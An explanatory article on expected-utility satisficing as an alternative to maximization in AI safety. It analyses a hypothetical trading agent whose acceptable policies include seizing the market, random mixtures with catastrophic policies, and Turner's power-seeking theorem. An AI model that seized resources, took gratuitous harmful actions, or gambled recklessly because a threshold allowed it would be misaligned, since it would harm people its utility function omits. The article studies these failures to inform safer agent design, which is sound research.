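# How Expected-Utility Satisficing Fails, and What Has Been Proposed to Repair It

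## What is a rule that accepts any policy with high enough expected utility?

Expected-utility satisficing is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty. An agent that follows it may adopt any plan whose results are, on average, at least as good as a threshold its designers chose beforehand, even if a better plan is available. AI safety researchers became interested in the rule as an alternative to maximization, the standard model of an ideal agent in economics and computer science. They worried about what a very capable maximizer would do with a goal that its designers had written down slightly wrong.

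### The rule and its terms

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it might meet. It can include random choices, such as tossing a coin each morning and trading only on heads. A utility function assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the designers want the agent to prefer. Because of chance, one policy can lead to many outcomes. Its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability. A policy that yields a utility of 100 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise has an expected utility of 30, although it never yields 30.

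The usual measure of how far results scatter around that average is the variance. It is the squared gap between each possible utility and the expected utility, averaged using the same probabilities. For the policy above, the variance is 0.3 × 70² + 0.7 × 30² = 2,100. A policy that yields 30 for certain has the same expected utility and a variance of zero.

An expected-utility satisficer has a utility function U and a threshold c. A policy is acceptable to it if and only if

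E[U | policy] ≥ c,

where E[U | policy] is the expected utility of following that policy. All the policies that pass make up the acceptable set. Only one number per policy enters the test, so two policies with equal averages get the same verdict however different their variances are. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which studies a wide range of decision rules, lists satisficing among those that depend on the options only through their expected utilities.

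The inequality has no upper limit. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes an agent that aims for an expected total of at least e as a form of satisficer, and any expected total from e up to the highest attainable value fulfils that aim. If the designers set the threshold at that highest value, only maximizing policies pass, so the satisficer becomes a maximizer. If they set it any higher, no policy passes.

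### A trading agent with a threshold of 10

Consider an agent that trades on a stock market. Its utility function counts only trading profit, and its designers have set c = 10. It has five policies to choose from. Steady is ordinary trading. Idle is doing nothing. Long shot is a bet that pays 1,000,000 with probability 1 in 50,000 and otherwise pays nothing. Seizure is taking control of the market, which brings in 1,000 and gravely harms everyone else who depends on it. Seize-and-discard is Seizure followed by throwing away all but 12 of the profit.

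| Policy | Expected utility | Variance | Chance of profit | Harm the utility function omits | Passes at c = 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 12 | 0 | 100% | None | Yes |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0% | None | No |
| Long shot | 20 | about 20 million | 0.002% | None | Yes |
| Seizure | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | Grave | Yes |
| Seize-and-discard | 12 | 0 | 100% | Grave | Yes |

The variance of Long shot comes almost entirely from its one winning outcome. The expected squared utility is 1,000,000² ÷ 50,000, or 20,000,000, and subtracting the square of the expected utility (20² = 400) leaves a variance of 19,999,600. The standard deviation is about 4,472, more than 200 times the expected utility.

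The utility function has no term for harm, so the harm column doesn't affect the calculation. A maximizer would choose Seizure, whose score of 1,000 is fifty times the next best. The satisficer may choose Seizure too, but it is free to choose Steady and trade normally, and that freedom was the attraction of the rule.

### Where the idea came from

The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who was working on a different problem. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) objected that the economics of the day assumed people could do calculations that they could not. An "economic man" had to assign a definite value to every possible outcome and, in the version of the theory that uses averages, also a definite probability. Simon saw no evidence that anyone did this in situations of any complexity.

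Simon substituted a much cruder scale, on which someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as an acceptable price and sort all offers into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A seller who finds both $16,000 and $25,000 satisfactory would still prefer $25,000. One of Simon's answers to this objection was that the two offers may never be available at the same time, because offers arrive one after another and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon (1978) described the general procedure in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*. A decision maker forms an aspiration about how good an option to hope for, searches, and takes the first option that meets it. The aspiration rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce.

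Satisficing saves effort. Simon tried a satisficing procedure on two chess positions, where a sequence of sixteen moves allows roughly 10²⁴ legal variations, and found that he needed to examine fewer than 100. Machine learning has largely kept this sense of the word. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives a standard definition in which a learner explores until it finds an action whose value is above its aspiration level, then sticks with that action.

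The rule in AI safety is a test on whole policies, and the agent applying it may be able to work out the expected utility of every policy, including the best. If it can, Simon's reason for stopping early no longer applies. The philosopher David Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, defends satisficing as a way to end a search, as when a diner takes the first adequate meal on a cafeteria line. But if the options are already laid out and ranked, he finds it "hard to see the point" of choosing a worse one. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) conclude in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when a decision maker knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, and that it can do better when nobody can determine the optimal action. A powerful agent with a complete list of policies and their expected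 utilities is in the first situation, where the traditional case for satisficing is weakest, so any case for the AI version has to rest on something other than saving the effort of search.

The second difference, which matters more for what goes wrong, is that Simon's 1955 procedure looked for an option whose possible outcomes were all satisfactory. His paper placed averages under the classical theory he was attacking, as the rule "maximize the expected value". The AI version combines Simon's threshold with that theory's average. Long shot ends at 0 in 49,999 cases out of 50,000, so Simon's procedure would reject it for falling well short of 10. The expected-utility satisficer accepts it because its average is 20.

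### Why anyone proposed it for AI

The case for satisficing in AI is based on distrust of the utility function. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes the worry that if an accurate description of human values is altered and the world is optimized for the altered version, the result may be worthless by the original standard. Some alteration is likely because people find their values hard to specify. The paper connects this worry to Goodhart's law, the observation that optimizing for a proxy for what one wants can lead to undesirable outcomes, and notes that researchers have responded by proposing alternatives to utility maximizers.

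*New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of work by its researcher Jessica Taylor, describes a maximizer much like the trading agent above. Its task is to win money on the stock market, and it has no regard for whether it causes a crash. The highest-scoring policy is more worrying than an arbitrary one because a policy can score well either by doing the job well or by doing things whose harm the utility function leaves out. Ordinary skill at trading gets the agent a score of 12, but reaching 1,000 requires control of the market. Seizure scores that high only because the designers left out the harm it does. Had they subtracted 5,000 for that harm, it would have scored −4,000. A search for the top score therefore tends to find harms the designers left out, and a more capable search finds more of them.

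Settling for less should weaken that tendency. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the options to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks at random is very likely safe, whereas someone who optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing from only the bad apples. Suppose 1,000 policies reach the threshold and the highest-scoring one is the only harmful one. A maximizer always picks it, while an agent that chooses uniformly at random from the 1,000 picks it with probability 1 in 1,000. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another motive, using the example of an agent that gathers resources alongside others. Its designers might want it to stop once it has what it needs, so that it does not harm the others by taking more.

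MIRI defines satisficing as selecting actions that reach some minimal threshold of expected utility. It suggests that agents that look for good strategies, not necessarily the best, "seem less likely" to arrive at extraordinary ones. The announcement adds that this would reduce the benefits of very capable systems along with the risks. The argument also depends on how the agent chooses among acceptable options. In the apple example, the protection comes from choosing at random, which the inequality E[U | policy] ≥ c does not require.

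A low threshold also does not guarantee modest behaviour. Schmidtz distinguishes satisficing from moderation, which concerns how much a person wants. Someone whose idea of a satisfactory life is to be a millionaire by thirty can be a satisficer and still be quite immoderate. By contrast, the trading agent has a modest target of 10 but no limit on how it reaches it.

### Capped utilities and target-chasing

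People often confuse the satisficer with two other agents that also seem to treat some amount as enough. One maximizes the expected value of a capped utility, which counts profit only up to 10. The other maximizes the probability of reaching 10. Both maximize a new utility function, whereas the satisficer keeps the original one and accepts any policy whose expected utility is high enough.

Stuart Armstrong draws this distinction in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). He writes that an agent content with a certain level of utility is just a maximizer with a bounded utility function, whereas his satisficer is content with a certain level of *expected* utility. In his example, a satisficer values paperclips one for one and has a target of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximizer with bounded utility would obsessively keep recounting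 its clips, since each recount makes it slightly surer.

*Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer*, a forum question about whether one can rewrite a satisficer as a maximizer, uses a threshold of 1/2 to distinguish a satisficer, which works with min(E[U], 1/2), from an agent that maximizes E[min(U, 1/2)]. The satisficer averages utility over outcomes and then caps the result, while the other agent caps the utility of each outcome before averaging. The order makes no difference for policies with a certain result, so Steady in the trading example comes to 10 either way. Long shot fully meets the satisficer's target, since min(20, 10) = 10, but its capped average is 10 ÷ 50,000 = 0.0002. A commenter on Armstrong's post gave a more extreme example, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which averages 10 and so satisfies an agent with a target of 9.

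On gambles, the capped maximizer looks like the more sensible of the two, but it has a different fault when ordinary behaviour carries any risk. Suppose that Steady had one chance in 1,000 of ending at 0, while Seizure remained certain. Steady's capped average would drop to 9.99 and its probability of reaching the target to 0.999, while Seizure's capped average would be 10 and its probability 1. The capped maximizer and the target-chaser would both have to seize the market for a gain of one part in a thousand. Steady's plain expected utility would be 11.988, which is still above 10, so the satisficer could go on trading.

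Changing the shape of the utility function does not remove this pressure. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that flattening the function at high levels of reward would not stop an agent from trying to maximize it. The paper suggests considering a utility function that falls once the agent has received a satisfactory amount. Such an agent would have a reason not to accumulate profit beyond that amount, but as a maximizer it would still have a reason to make sure it reached the point where utility is highest.

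The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. In his example, the task is to paint one car pink and then stop. A natural first attempt gives the agent a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that further pink cars add nothing. But in an uncertain world the agent always has more to do, because a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success still ranks above one with 0.999. Yudkowsky states a sufficient condition for disaster: if for every option there is a better one that uses one more erg, a tiny unit of energy, the agent will use up all the energy in the universe. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it very slightly more likely that at least one car is pink, then doing so maximizes expected utility.

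He then considers keeping the 0-or-1 utility and letting the agent carry out any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. With this utility function, expected utility equals the probability of success. That is not true of the trading agent, whose Long shot has a high average and almost no chance of profit. Under the 0.95 rule, the agent may paint the car, leave it at a 95% chance of having succeeded, and stop, because the rule gives it no reason to raise that probability further. But the rule doesn't require it to stop there, since a plan that commandeers a galaxy to reach 0.99999999 is also above 0.95.

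## Why does the rule not settle what the agent does?

All of the trading agent's policies except Idle pass the test at c = 10, and the inequality does not rank the four that pass. The agent can follow only one, so its choice also depends on a selection rule, which may be the order of a search, a random number, a second measure of quality, or an accident of how the programmers wrote the code. Two satisficers with the same utility function and threshold but different selection rules can behave completely differently.

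A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* asked what the agent does when it has two ways of satisfying its goal. One reply was that a maximizer has the same problem. That is true in principle, but a satisficer needs a tie-breaker whenever two or more policies meet the threshold. A maximizer needs one only when policies tie exactly for the highest expected utility, which another reply called rare in the real world.

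### One button, many plans

In March 2015 Stuart Armstrong illustrated the problem with an agent that makes paperclips. Its utility is the square of the number it makes, and its threshold is an expected utility of 0.5. Within the next minute it can press a button that makes a single paperclip. Pressing the button meets the threshold, because one paperclip has a utility of 1² = 1.

The rule also permits any longer plan that includes pressing the button. The agent could send out a subagent to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button. It could write a giant work of Harry Potter fan fiction, force people on Reddit to think up creative ways of pressing the button, and carry out the best one. It could also turn itself into a maximizer, which would press the button too. Some odd terms that Armstrong wrote into the utility function, such as a minute reward for human frowns once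 there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ paperclips, would then begin to affect its choices.

The example works because a plan can fall short of the maximum and still meet the threshold. A plan that ends in a button press only half the time still averages 0.5 and passes. More generally, an agent can add any activity to an acceptable policy, and the combined policy remains acceptable unless the addition pulls expected utility below c. Steady's expected utility is 2 above its threshold, so the trading agent could spend up to 2 units of profit on anything. If the utility function doesn't count a certain harm, adding that harm does not itself lower expected utility.

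Armstrong concluded that people imagine a satisficer as doing the minimum required to reach its goal, but nobody has defined "minimum required". If designers want low effort or low impact, they have to build it in deliberately. Six days later, in *Defining a limited satisficer*, he tried to describe the agent people have in mind. It makes as little effort as it can, disturbs the outside world no more than it has to, and accepts failure if it can't reach its goal without causing upheaval.

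That last trait contradicts the formal rule. If a change in the market made Steady and Long shot impossible, the intuitive satisficer would settle for Idle, but the formal one could not, because Idle scores 0 and the only remaining policies that score above 10 involve seizing the market. Armstrong acknowledged that he was using the word informally, for an agent whose threshold would depend on how hard the utility is to get. He listed some properties such an agent should have, none of which follows from U and c. For instance, its existence should make little difference to agents with other goals, and it should not have large impacts for small gains in utility.

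### The best policy always passes

If any available policy has an expected utility of at least c, then the policy with the highest expected utility also passes. Mild policies are not guaranteed to pass.

Changing the threshold doesn't help. If the designers raise c from 10 to 15, Steady and Seize-and-discard drop out, while Long shot and Seizure remain. At 25, only Seizure is left. If they lower c to 0, Idle is added and nothing is removed. A threshold removes policies only from the bottom of the ranking, so any value of c that allows a mild policy such as Steady also allows Seizure.

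The rule can also leave the agent's internal reasoning open. Arbital points out that many steps in an agent's reasoning involve taking some high-ranking solution to a smaller problem, and that taking the highest-ranking one is often as easy as taking a random one. An agent could therefore optimize hard on many of these smaller problems without deciding to become a maximizer, and its overall policy would still satisfy the rule.

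### Four selection rules

The acceptable set at c = 10 gives very different results under different selection rules.

| Selection rule | What the trading agent does | What safety depends on |
|---|---|---|
| First found | Follows whichever of the four policies its search reaches first | The order of the search |
| Uniformly random | Follows each of the four with probability 1/4, so causes grave harm half the time | The share of acceptable policies that are harmful |
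| Worst case | Follows one of the two seizure policies | Whether every acceptable policy is harmless |
| Second criterion, here least harm | Follows Steady or Long shot | The quality of the criterion |

Taking the first acceptable option is closest to what Simon had in mind. A commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* showed that it makes the agent's behaviour fully definite. Given a utility function, a threshold and a sequence of proposals to consider, anyone can work out which solution the agent will pick. The difficulty moves into the sequence. The commenter suggested arranging it by effort and harm to others. An agent that has to keep a room at the right brightness would then consider adjusting the curtains very early and launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and it would almost certainly never get as far as a mission to destroy the sun. If n(x) measures the effort and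 harm of a solution x, this amounts to

minimize n(x) subject to u(x) ≥ c.

Sorting every possible solution this way would lose the computational simplicity that makes satisficing attractive, so the commenter settled for a sequence in which n generally rises. Another commenter warned against assuming that it takes effort to disturb the world. If the agent sees "make 10 paperclips" and "make 10 paperclips and kill all humans" as nearly the same plan, it may choose whichever it finds first. Armstrong agreed that this was the problem.

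Random choice doesn't depend on search order, and in the apple-heap example it reduced the risk to 1 in 1,000. With the trading agent the risk is 1 in 2, because two of the four acceptable policies involve seizing the market. Jobst Heitzig, who designs agents that pursue aspirations instead of maximizing, doubts that unsafe ways of reaching a goal are generally rare enough for random choice to be safe. He adds that drawing a whole policy at random may be computationally intractable when a task takes many steps. The figure of 1 in 2 also depends on how one counts policies, a problem covered in its own section below.

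People who don't know how the agent picks among acceptable policies can apply the worst-case rule, which assumes that the agent will follow whichever one does the most damage by human standards. They then ask whether they could tolerate the result. Under this rule a satisficer is never safer than a maximizer. The maximizer's policy meets any threshold that some policy can meet, so the worst acceptable policy is always at least as bad as the maximizer's. The standard is harsh, but it shows that the threshold alone can't make satisficing safer than maximizing. Anyone who claims that it is safer has to rely on some fact about the selection rule.

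Choosing by a second criterion builds such a fact into the design. If the trading agent picks the least harmful acceptable policy, it avoids both seizures, but Steady and Long shot still tie, so it needs something further, such as the chance of making a profit, to choose between them. The second criterion may also be flawed, just as the utility function was. Arbital argues that an agent that reduces its impact as much as it can will search through strange extremes for ever smaller reductions, and that such a search tends to break a measure of impact with even a subtle flaw. Arbital favors an agent that gets its impact fairly low and then stops reducing it. This sets a threshold on the second criterion, so several policies may pass both tests, and the agent again needs a way to choose among them.

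### Turner's counting argument

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner argued that satisficers tend to seek power. He and Prasad Tadepalli published the underlying theorem in 2022 in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Their satisficer chooses uniformly at random from the options whose expected utility reaches the threshold.

The paper's small example comes from the video game Pac-Man and has three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he survives and gets a cherry, or he survives and gets an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. With a threshold of 3, the endings worth 10 and 5 pass, and the agent picks each with probability 1/2. In two of the six assignments death is worth 0, so the agent survives for certain. In the other four, death passes along with one of the fruits, and the agent survives half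 the time. Survival is therefore likelier than death in two assignments and equally likely in four. A caption in the paper says that two thirds of the assignments strictly favour survival for every rule it illustrates, which is right for the maximizer but not for this satisficer. With a threshold of 6, only the ending worth 10 would pass, so the agent would survive in four assignments and die in two, as a maximizer would.

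Averaged over the six assignments, the probability of survival is 2/3 at either threshold. It is also 2/3 for an agent that *minimizes* utility. This is because averaging over every assignment makes the three endings equally likely, and two of them require Pac-Man to stay alive.

The general theorem compares a small set of options, A, with a larger set, B. It makes two main assumptions:

- B contains n copies of A. This means that there are n ways of swapping the labels of outcomes, each of which turns A into a different part of B and leaves the agent's full set of options unchanged. In the example, swapping death with the cherry gives one copy and swapping death with the apple gives another, so n = 2.
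- The probability that the agent chooses an option depends only on the expected utilities of the options.

Shuffling the values of any utility function among the outcomes, in every possible way, gives a set of versions of that function. The theorem is that the versions that make B likelier than A are at least n times as numerous as those that make A likelier than B. The proof turns each version that favours A into n versions that favour B, one for each swap, and no two of the resulting versions are the same.

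Having more members than A does not guarantee that B contains a copy of A. For example, if A contains one certain outcome and B contains two gambles, B contains no copy of A, because relabelling a certain outcome only gives another certain outcome.

An agent with more power can bring about more outcomes. The paper's larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that starts in a single room. Far more of the screens possible after 1,000 steps lie beyond that room than inside it, so if an agent chooses which screen to end on, most ways of assigning utilities to screens lead it to leave. Even an agent that picks the final screen at random will usually leave. Picking a random outcome is different from acting at random, and the paper compares it to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than randomly turning the steering wheel.

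The theorem counts utility functions without assigning them probabilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* states that its results do not prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) goes much further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He criticises an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues about optimal agents, which relies on the same kind of counting. Thorstad argues that an agent acts on the values it has, and that facts about shuffled versions of those values tell us little about what it will do. For example, someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions greatly increases the number of shuffled versions that favour a crime, but it hardly makes the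 person more likely to have turned out a criminal.

Thorstad also uses the counting to argue against relying on it. In these theorems, being shut down usually appears as a single state that the agent can never leave, which is why so few utility functions favour it. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave the network. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most utility functions favour going there. Either this is an easy fix for power-seeking, or a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour.

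This is a good reason not to read "most utility functions" as "most of the agents people are likely to build". The trading agent's designers chose profit on purpose rather than drawing it at random from shuffled alternatives. But the objection is less reassuring about a satisficer that chooses at random. Even with its utility function fixed, such an agent chooses among all the options that pass, and in the trading example half of the options that pass under the designers' actual utility function are harmful. The risk from this agent depends on how much of its actual acceptable set is dangerous, which neither the theorem nor Thorstad's reply can determine.

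Heitzig accepts that Turner's argument applies to satisficers that choose at random, but argues that they shouldn't choose that way. An agent with a modest goal usually has many ways to reach it, and Heitzig wants to use that freedom to select a policy by explicit safety criteria. Turner had claimed that no scheme based on expected utility would escape the tendency. Heitzig said that he could find no formal proof of this, and suspected that the claim relied on an unstated assumption of uniformly random choice. The 2022 paper answers that narrower objection by proving the result for *any* rule that depends only on expected utilities, provided B contains the copies of A.

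But the theorem doesn't cover Heitzig's proposal, because the agent also checks for harm. If the utilities of Steady and Seizure were swapped, an agent that looked only at expected utilities would swap how it treated the two policies, while Heitzig's would still avoid Seizure. Turner himself mentioned a similar way out, a decision procedure with a built-in bias towards harmless options, such as one that imitates people. An agent that the theorem doesn't cover may still be unsafe, because its criterion may be a bad one. Heitzig also notes that some natural criteria may require too much computation.

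### Choosing a worse option for no reason

Moral philosophers who have debated satisficing as a principle for people object mainly that a satisficer may choose a needlessly worse option, whereas the main worry in AI safety is that it may do something extreme.

Michael Slote, the philosopher best known for defending such moderation, discussed people who turn down a snack they would have enjoyed or accept less than the highest possible offer for a house. According to Chris Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing*, even Slote held that there is a standing reason to choose the better option, and his moderate person needs a separate reason, such as not needing more, to justify taking less. Ben Bradley objected in 2006 that satisficing permits a "completely gratuitous" suboptimal act. Seize-and-discard is a fair example, since the agent throws away 988 units of profit for no reason that appears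 in its utility function.

Tucker's defence depends on distinguishing reasons that *require* a choice from reasons that only *justify* it. Ignoring a reason of the first kind is wrong unless something outweighs it, while a person is free to act on a reason of the second kind or not. He proposes that when an option is not good enough, the fact that another is better requires us to prefer the better one. When an option is good enough, the extra value of a better one only justifies choosing it. Someone who can have either 9,000,000 or 9,000,001 units of well-being may therefore take the smaller amount, and the choice is not gratuitous because the 9,000,000 units are themselves the reason for it.

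Many philosophers deny that a reason can justify without requiring anything. Tucker replies that they have mostly assumed this and have given no real argument for it. He also finds no good existing argument for satisficing, and he doesn't claim to have shown that it is right. He calls the result "a kind of stalemate".

Even if Tucker is right, his defence offers little to the designers of an AI system. It would show that each good-enough option is permissible, which leaves the choice among them open. It also concerns people who know how their options really rank, whereas the designers of the trading agent want it to pass up Seizure because they don't trust the ranking. Tucker uses a separate term, motivated submaximization, for aiming at as much good as possible but accepting less because of an independent consideration, such as another person's rights. Most philosophers find that much easier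 to defend, and it is closer to what the designers want. But the agent itself would have to act on the independent consideration, and the test E[U | policy] ≥ c doesn't include one.

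## How can reckless gambles pass a test on the average?

The trading agent can draw a random number and use it to choose which policy on its list to follow. This mixture of policies is itself a policy, so the same test applies to it.

### Mixing a good policy with a bad one

Suppose that one policy has an expected utility of H, above the threshold, and another has an expected utility of L, below it. The agent follows the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. The expected utility of the mixture is

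pH + (1 − p)L.

On a graph with p along the bottom, this is a straight line that rises from L to H, which is why mathematicians call expected utility linear in mixtures. The mixture passes wherever the line is at or above c. Solving for p gives

p ≥ (c − L)/(H − L).

Idle is worth 0 and fails the test at c = 10, while Seizure is worth 1,000. The formula gives a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. An agent that seizes the market with that probability and otherwise does nothing has an expected utility of exactly 10, so the mixture is acceptable even though it makes no profit 99% of the time.

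The second policy can be much worse than doing nothing. For example, a policy called Ruin might lose the designers 1,000 for certain. The formula then gives (10 + 1,000)/(1,000 + 1,000) = 0.505, so the agent may follow Seizure with probability 50.5% and Ruin with probability 49.5%. The average is 505 − 495 = 10, even though the agent will either gravely harm everyone else in the market or ruin its designers.

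Rearranging the formula shows that the bad policy can make up at most (H − c)/(H − L) of the mixture. This share grows with the good policy's score, H.

| Good policy | Largest share of Idle | Largest share of Ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Steady (12) | 16.7% | 0.2% |
| Long shot (20) | 50% | 1.0% |
| Seizure (1,000) | 99% | 49.5% |
| Seizure, if it brought in 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.9% |

Steady scores only slightly above the threshold, so a mixture of Steady and Ruin passes only if Ruin's share is tiny. A policy with an enormous score can be mixed with a substantial share of almost any other policy and still pass. If any policy scores strictly above the threshold, every other policy with a finite score can be part of some acceptable mixture, although its share may be small.

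Maximizers also rely on linearity, which is a feature of expected utility itself. Linearity corresponds to an axiom called independence, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used in 1944 to derive the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the axiom requires that a person's preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery. A maximizer never gains by mixing, because a mixture's average can't exceed the highest average among the lotteries in it. A satisficer only needs an average of at least c, and a mixture can reach that even when its average is far below that of the best lottery in it.

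An agent might also have a positive reason to mix. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* proves that every expected total an agent can achieve is a weighted average of the totals of policies that involve no randomness. So with a single measure such as profit, the agent can hit any expected total between the lowest and the highest attainable. The paper's algorithm uses this result. The agent picks one action freely, and if that action would push the expected total to one side of the target, the agent mixes in a "counteracting" action from the other side. If the trading agent had a target of exactly 12 and no ordinary trading available, it could average 12 by following Seizure with 1.2% probability and Idle otherwise.

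An upper limit on expected utility doesn't rule this out either. In *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong describes a satisficer that must keep its expected utility between two bounds. He observes that it may still follow a random mixture of an extreme, highly optimized policy and an inefficient one. If the bounds are 10 and 15, Seizure alone would exceed the upper one, but a mixture of 1% Seizure and 99% Idle has an expected utility of 10 and is allowed.

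Forbidding the agent to use random numbers wouldn't rule out these gambles, because a trading agent sees plenty of events that it can't predict and that have no bearing on its task. Suppose that it seizes the market if the volume of the day's first trade ends in 00, and does nothing otherwise. This policy is deterministic, but if all the endings from 00 to 99 are equally likely, it has the same expected utility as the 1% mixture.

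### Gambles that the world supplies

Long shot involves no mixing. The agent places the same bet every time, and the uncertainty is in the market.

The two kinds of gamble need different remedies. An average can't exceed every number in it, so every acceptable mixture contains at least one policy that would pass by itself. If the designers could remove Seizure from the agent's options, they would also remove the mixture of Seizure and Idle. Long shot contains no separate policy to remove, so they would have to reject the bet itself.

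Engineers face the same problem when they cap average cost, which is a threshold on expected utility with the sign reversed. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must get through a cave by one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks do 10 units of damage to the wheels. Tunnel B has no rocks. The expected damage must not exceed 5. A sensor reports whether tunnel A is rocky and is right 80% of the time.

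The expected damage in tunnel A is 0.8 × 10 = 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 0.2 × 10 = 2 if it reports none. The two reports are equally likely beforehand, so always taking tunnel A has an expected damage of exactly 5, which is allowed. The best policy under the constraint therefore sends the rover into tunnel A even after a report of rocks, although the safe tunnel is available and the rover would fail if it reapplied the test at that point. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

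They add that restricting the rover to policies without randomness would not fix the problem, since this policy has none. Its gamble depends on the sensor reading instead of a coin flip. In other problems of this type, the best policy does randomize, switching between a policy that breaks the limit and earns more and one that respects the limit and earns less. An agent that maximizes one quantity under a limit on the average of another therefore has an incentive to gamble, whereas a plain satisficer is allowed to gamble but has no incentive to.

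A similar problem arises when developers train language models to be both helpful and safe. A common method is to have a second model score each response for harm, with any score above zero counting as unsafe, and then to maximize helpfulness while keeping the average score at or below zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that very safe responses can then offset unsafe ones. If a model's responses to two prompts score −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the model passes even though the second response is unsafe.

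They tested this on a model whose average cost was already below zero while nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint did not make the model safer, because it already met the constraint. When they instead penalized each unsafe response and gave no credit for safe ones, the number of unsafe responses fell. The experiment is good evidence about tests on averages, but weaker evidence about reckless gambles, because the model wasn't risking anything for a small chance of a large gain. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to such gambles in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, objecting that an average is only one statistic of the distribution of costs and that a limit on it can miss rare catastrophes.

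### What the threshold guarantees

A threshold on the average does say something about the chance of a decent result, provided that utility has an upper limit. Let M be the highest utility that any outcome can have, and let t be some level below c that the designers would regard as tolerable. Write P for the probability that the agent's utility turns out to be at least t. In those cases the utility is at most M, and in all other cases it is below t. The expected utility is therefore at most P × M + (1 − P) × t. Since it must also be at least c,

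P ≥ (c − t)/(M − t).

This is the mixing formula with M in place of H and t in place of L. The least reliable policy that meets the threshold is a gamble between the best possible outcome and one just short of tolerable.

If utility runs from 0 to 1 and c is 0.8, the chance of reaching 0.5 is at least 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The guarantee is far weaker for the trading agent.

| Range of utility | Threshold | Tolerable level | Guaranteed chance of reaching it |
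|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0 to 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0 to 1,000,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.0005% |
| 0 upwards, no limit | 10 | 5 | None |

Whether a reckless gamble can pass depends on where the threshold falls in the range of possible utilities. A threshold of 0.8 is near the top of a scale from 0 to 1, so occasional good results can't bring the average up to it. A threshold of 10 is near the bottom of a scale from 0 to 1,000, so a rare success can make up for many failures.

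The designers could strengthen the guarantee by raising the threshold, but that would rule out the behaviour they wanted. On the scale from 0 to 1,000, guaranteeing at least a 60% chance of reaching 5 would need a threshold of 5 + 0.6 × 995 = 602. Steady scores 12, so it would fail, and only Seizure and mixtures consisting mostly of Seizure would pass. Ordinary trading scores low because the scale has to include outcomes as lucrative as taking over the market.

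A similar argument limits the variance. Let m be the lowest possible utility and μ the expected utility of the policy. Whatever utility U the agent ends up with, both M − U and U − m are zero or more, so their product is too. Taking the average of the product and rearranging gives

variance ≤ (M − μ)(μ − m).

A policy reaches this limit only if every outcome is at either the top or the bottom of the range. Long shot reaches it on a range from 0 to 1,000,000, where the formula gives 999,980 × 20 = 19,999,600, the variance calculated earlier. The mixture of 1% Seizure and 99% Idle also reaches the limit on a range from 0 to 1,000, with a variance of 990 × 10 = 9,900. Its standard deviation is about 99.5, roughly ten times its expected utility.

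The formula uses the policy's actual expected utility, μ, which may be well above the threshold c. This makes no difference when utility runs from 0 to 1 and c is 0.8, because the limit on the variance shrinks as μ rises from 0.8 towards 1. The variance is at most 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, compared with 0.25 without a threshold. On the scale from 0 to 1,000 with a threshold of 10, however, a policy can pass with an expected utility of 500 and a variance of 250,000. This is the largest variance possible on that scale, so the threshold does not lower the maximum variance.

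If utility has no upper limit, the guarantee no longer holds. For any probability p above zero, however small, a bet that yields a utility of 10/p with probability p and zero otherwise has an expected utility of 10.

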